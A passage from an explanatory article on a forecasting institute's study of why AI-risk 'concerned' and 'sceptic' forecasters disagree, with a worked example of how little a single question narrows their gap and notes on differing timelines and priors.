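The institute estimated that one of the top questions would close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of forecasters, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Such numbers tend to be small because consistent forecasters cannot expect their own view to move in a particular direction. Someone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. So a question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides also disagree about its answer.

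For example, suppose the concerned side gives a dangerous-capability finding a 40% chance, and would raise its risk estimate from 20% to 23.6% if it happened and lower it to 17.6% if it did not. The sceptics give the finding a 10% chance, and would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.6% if it happened and lower it to 0.07% if it did not. If the real chance is 25%, halfway between their forecasts, the concerned side's expected risk estimate falls to 19.1% and the sceptics' rises to 0.2%. The gap between the two estimates shrinks by about one percentage point, or 5% of its original size. At that rate it would take about 14 independent questions to halve the gap, and questions about AI are rarely independent.

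Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The outcome of a question that resolves in 2030 can help us judge whether 2045 is plausible, but it provides almost no evidence about 2450.

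The two sides also started from different priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The Bayesian aggregator and Peker and Wilkening's method both assume that everyone starts from the same prior, so neither fits these forecasters.

When the questions resolve in 2030, one side will probably look more accurate. The institute leaves open how much that should count when judging forecasts for 2100, and its earlier tournament gives little guidance, because short-run accuracy had a near-zero correlation with long-run views. A side could be right about what AI can do in 2030 and still be wrong about how well society will respond to it, one of the main points on which the groups disagreed.
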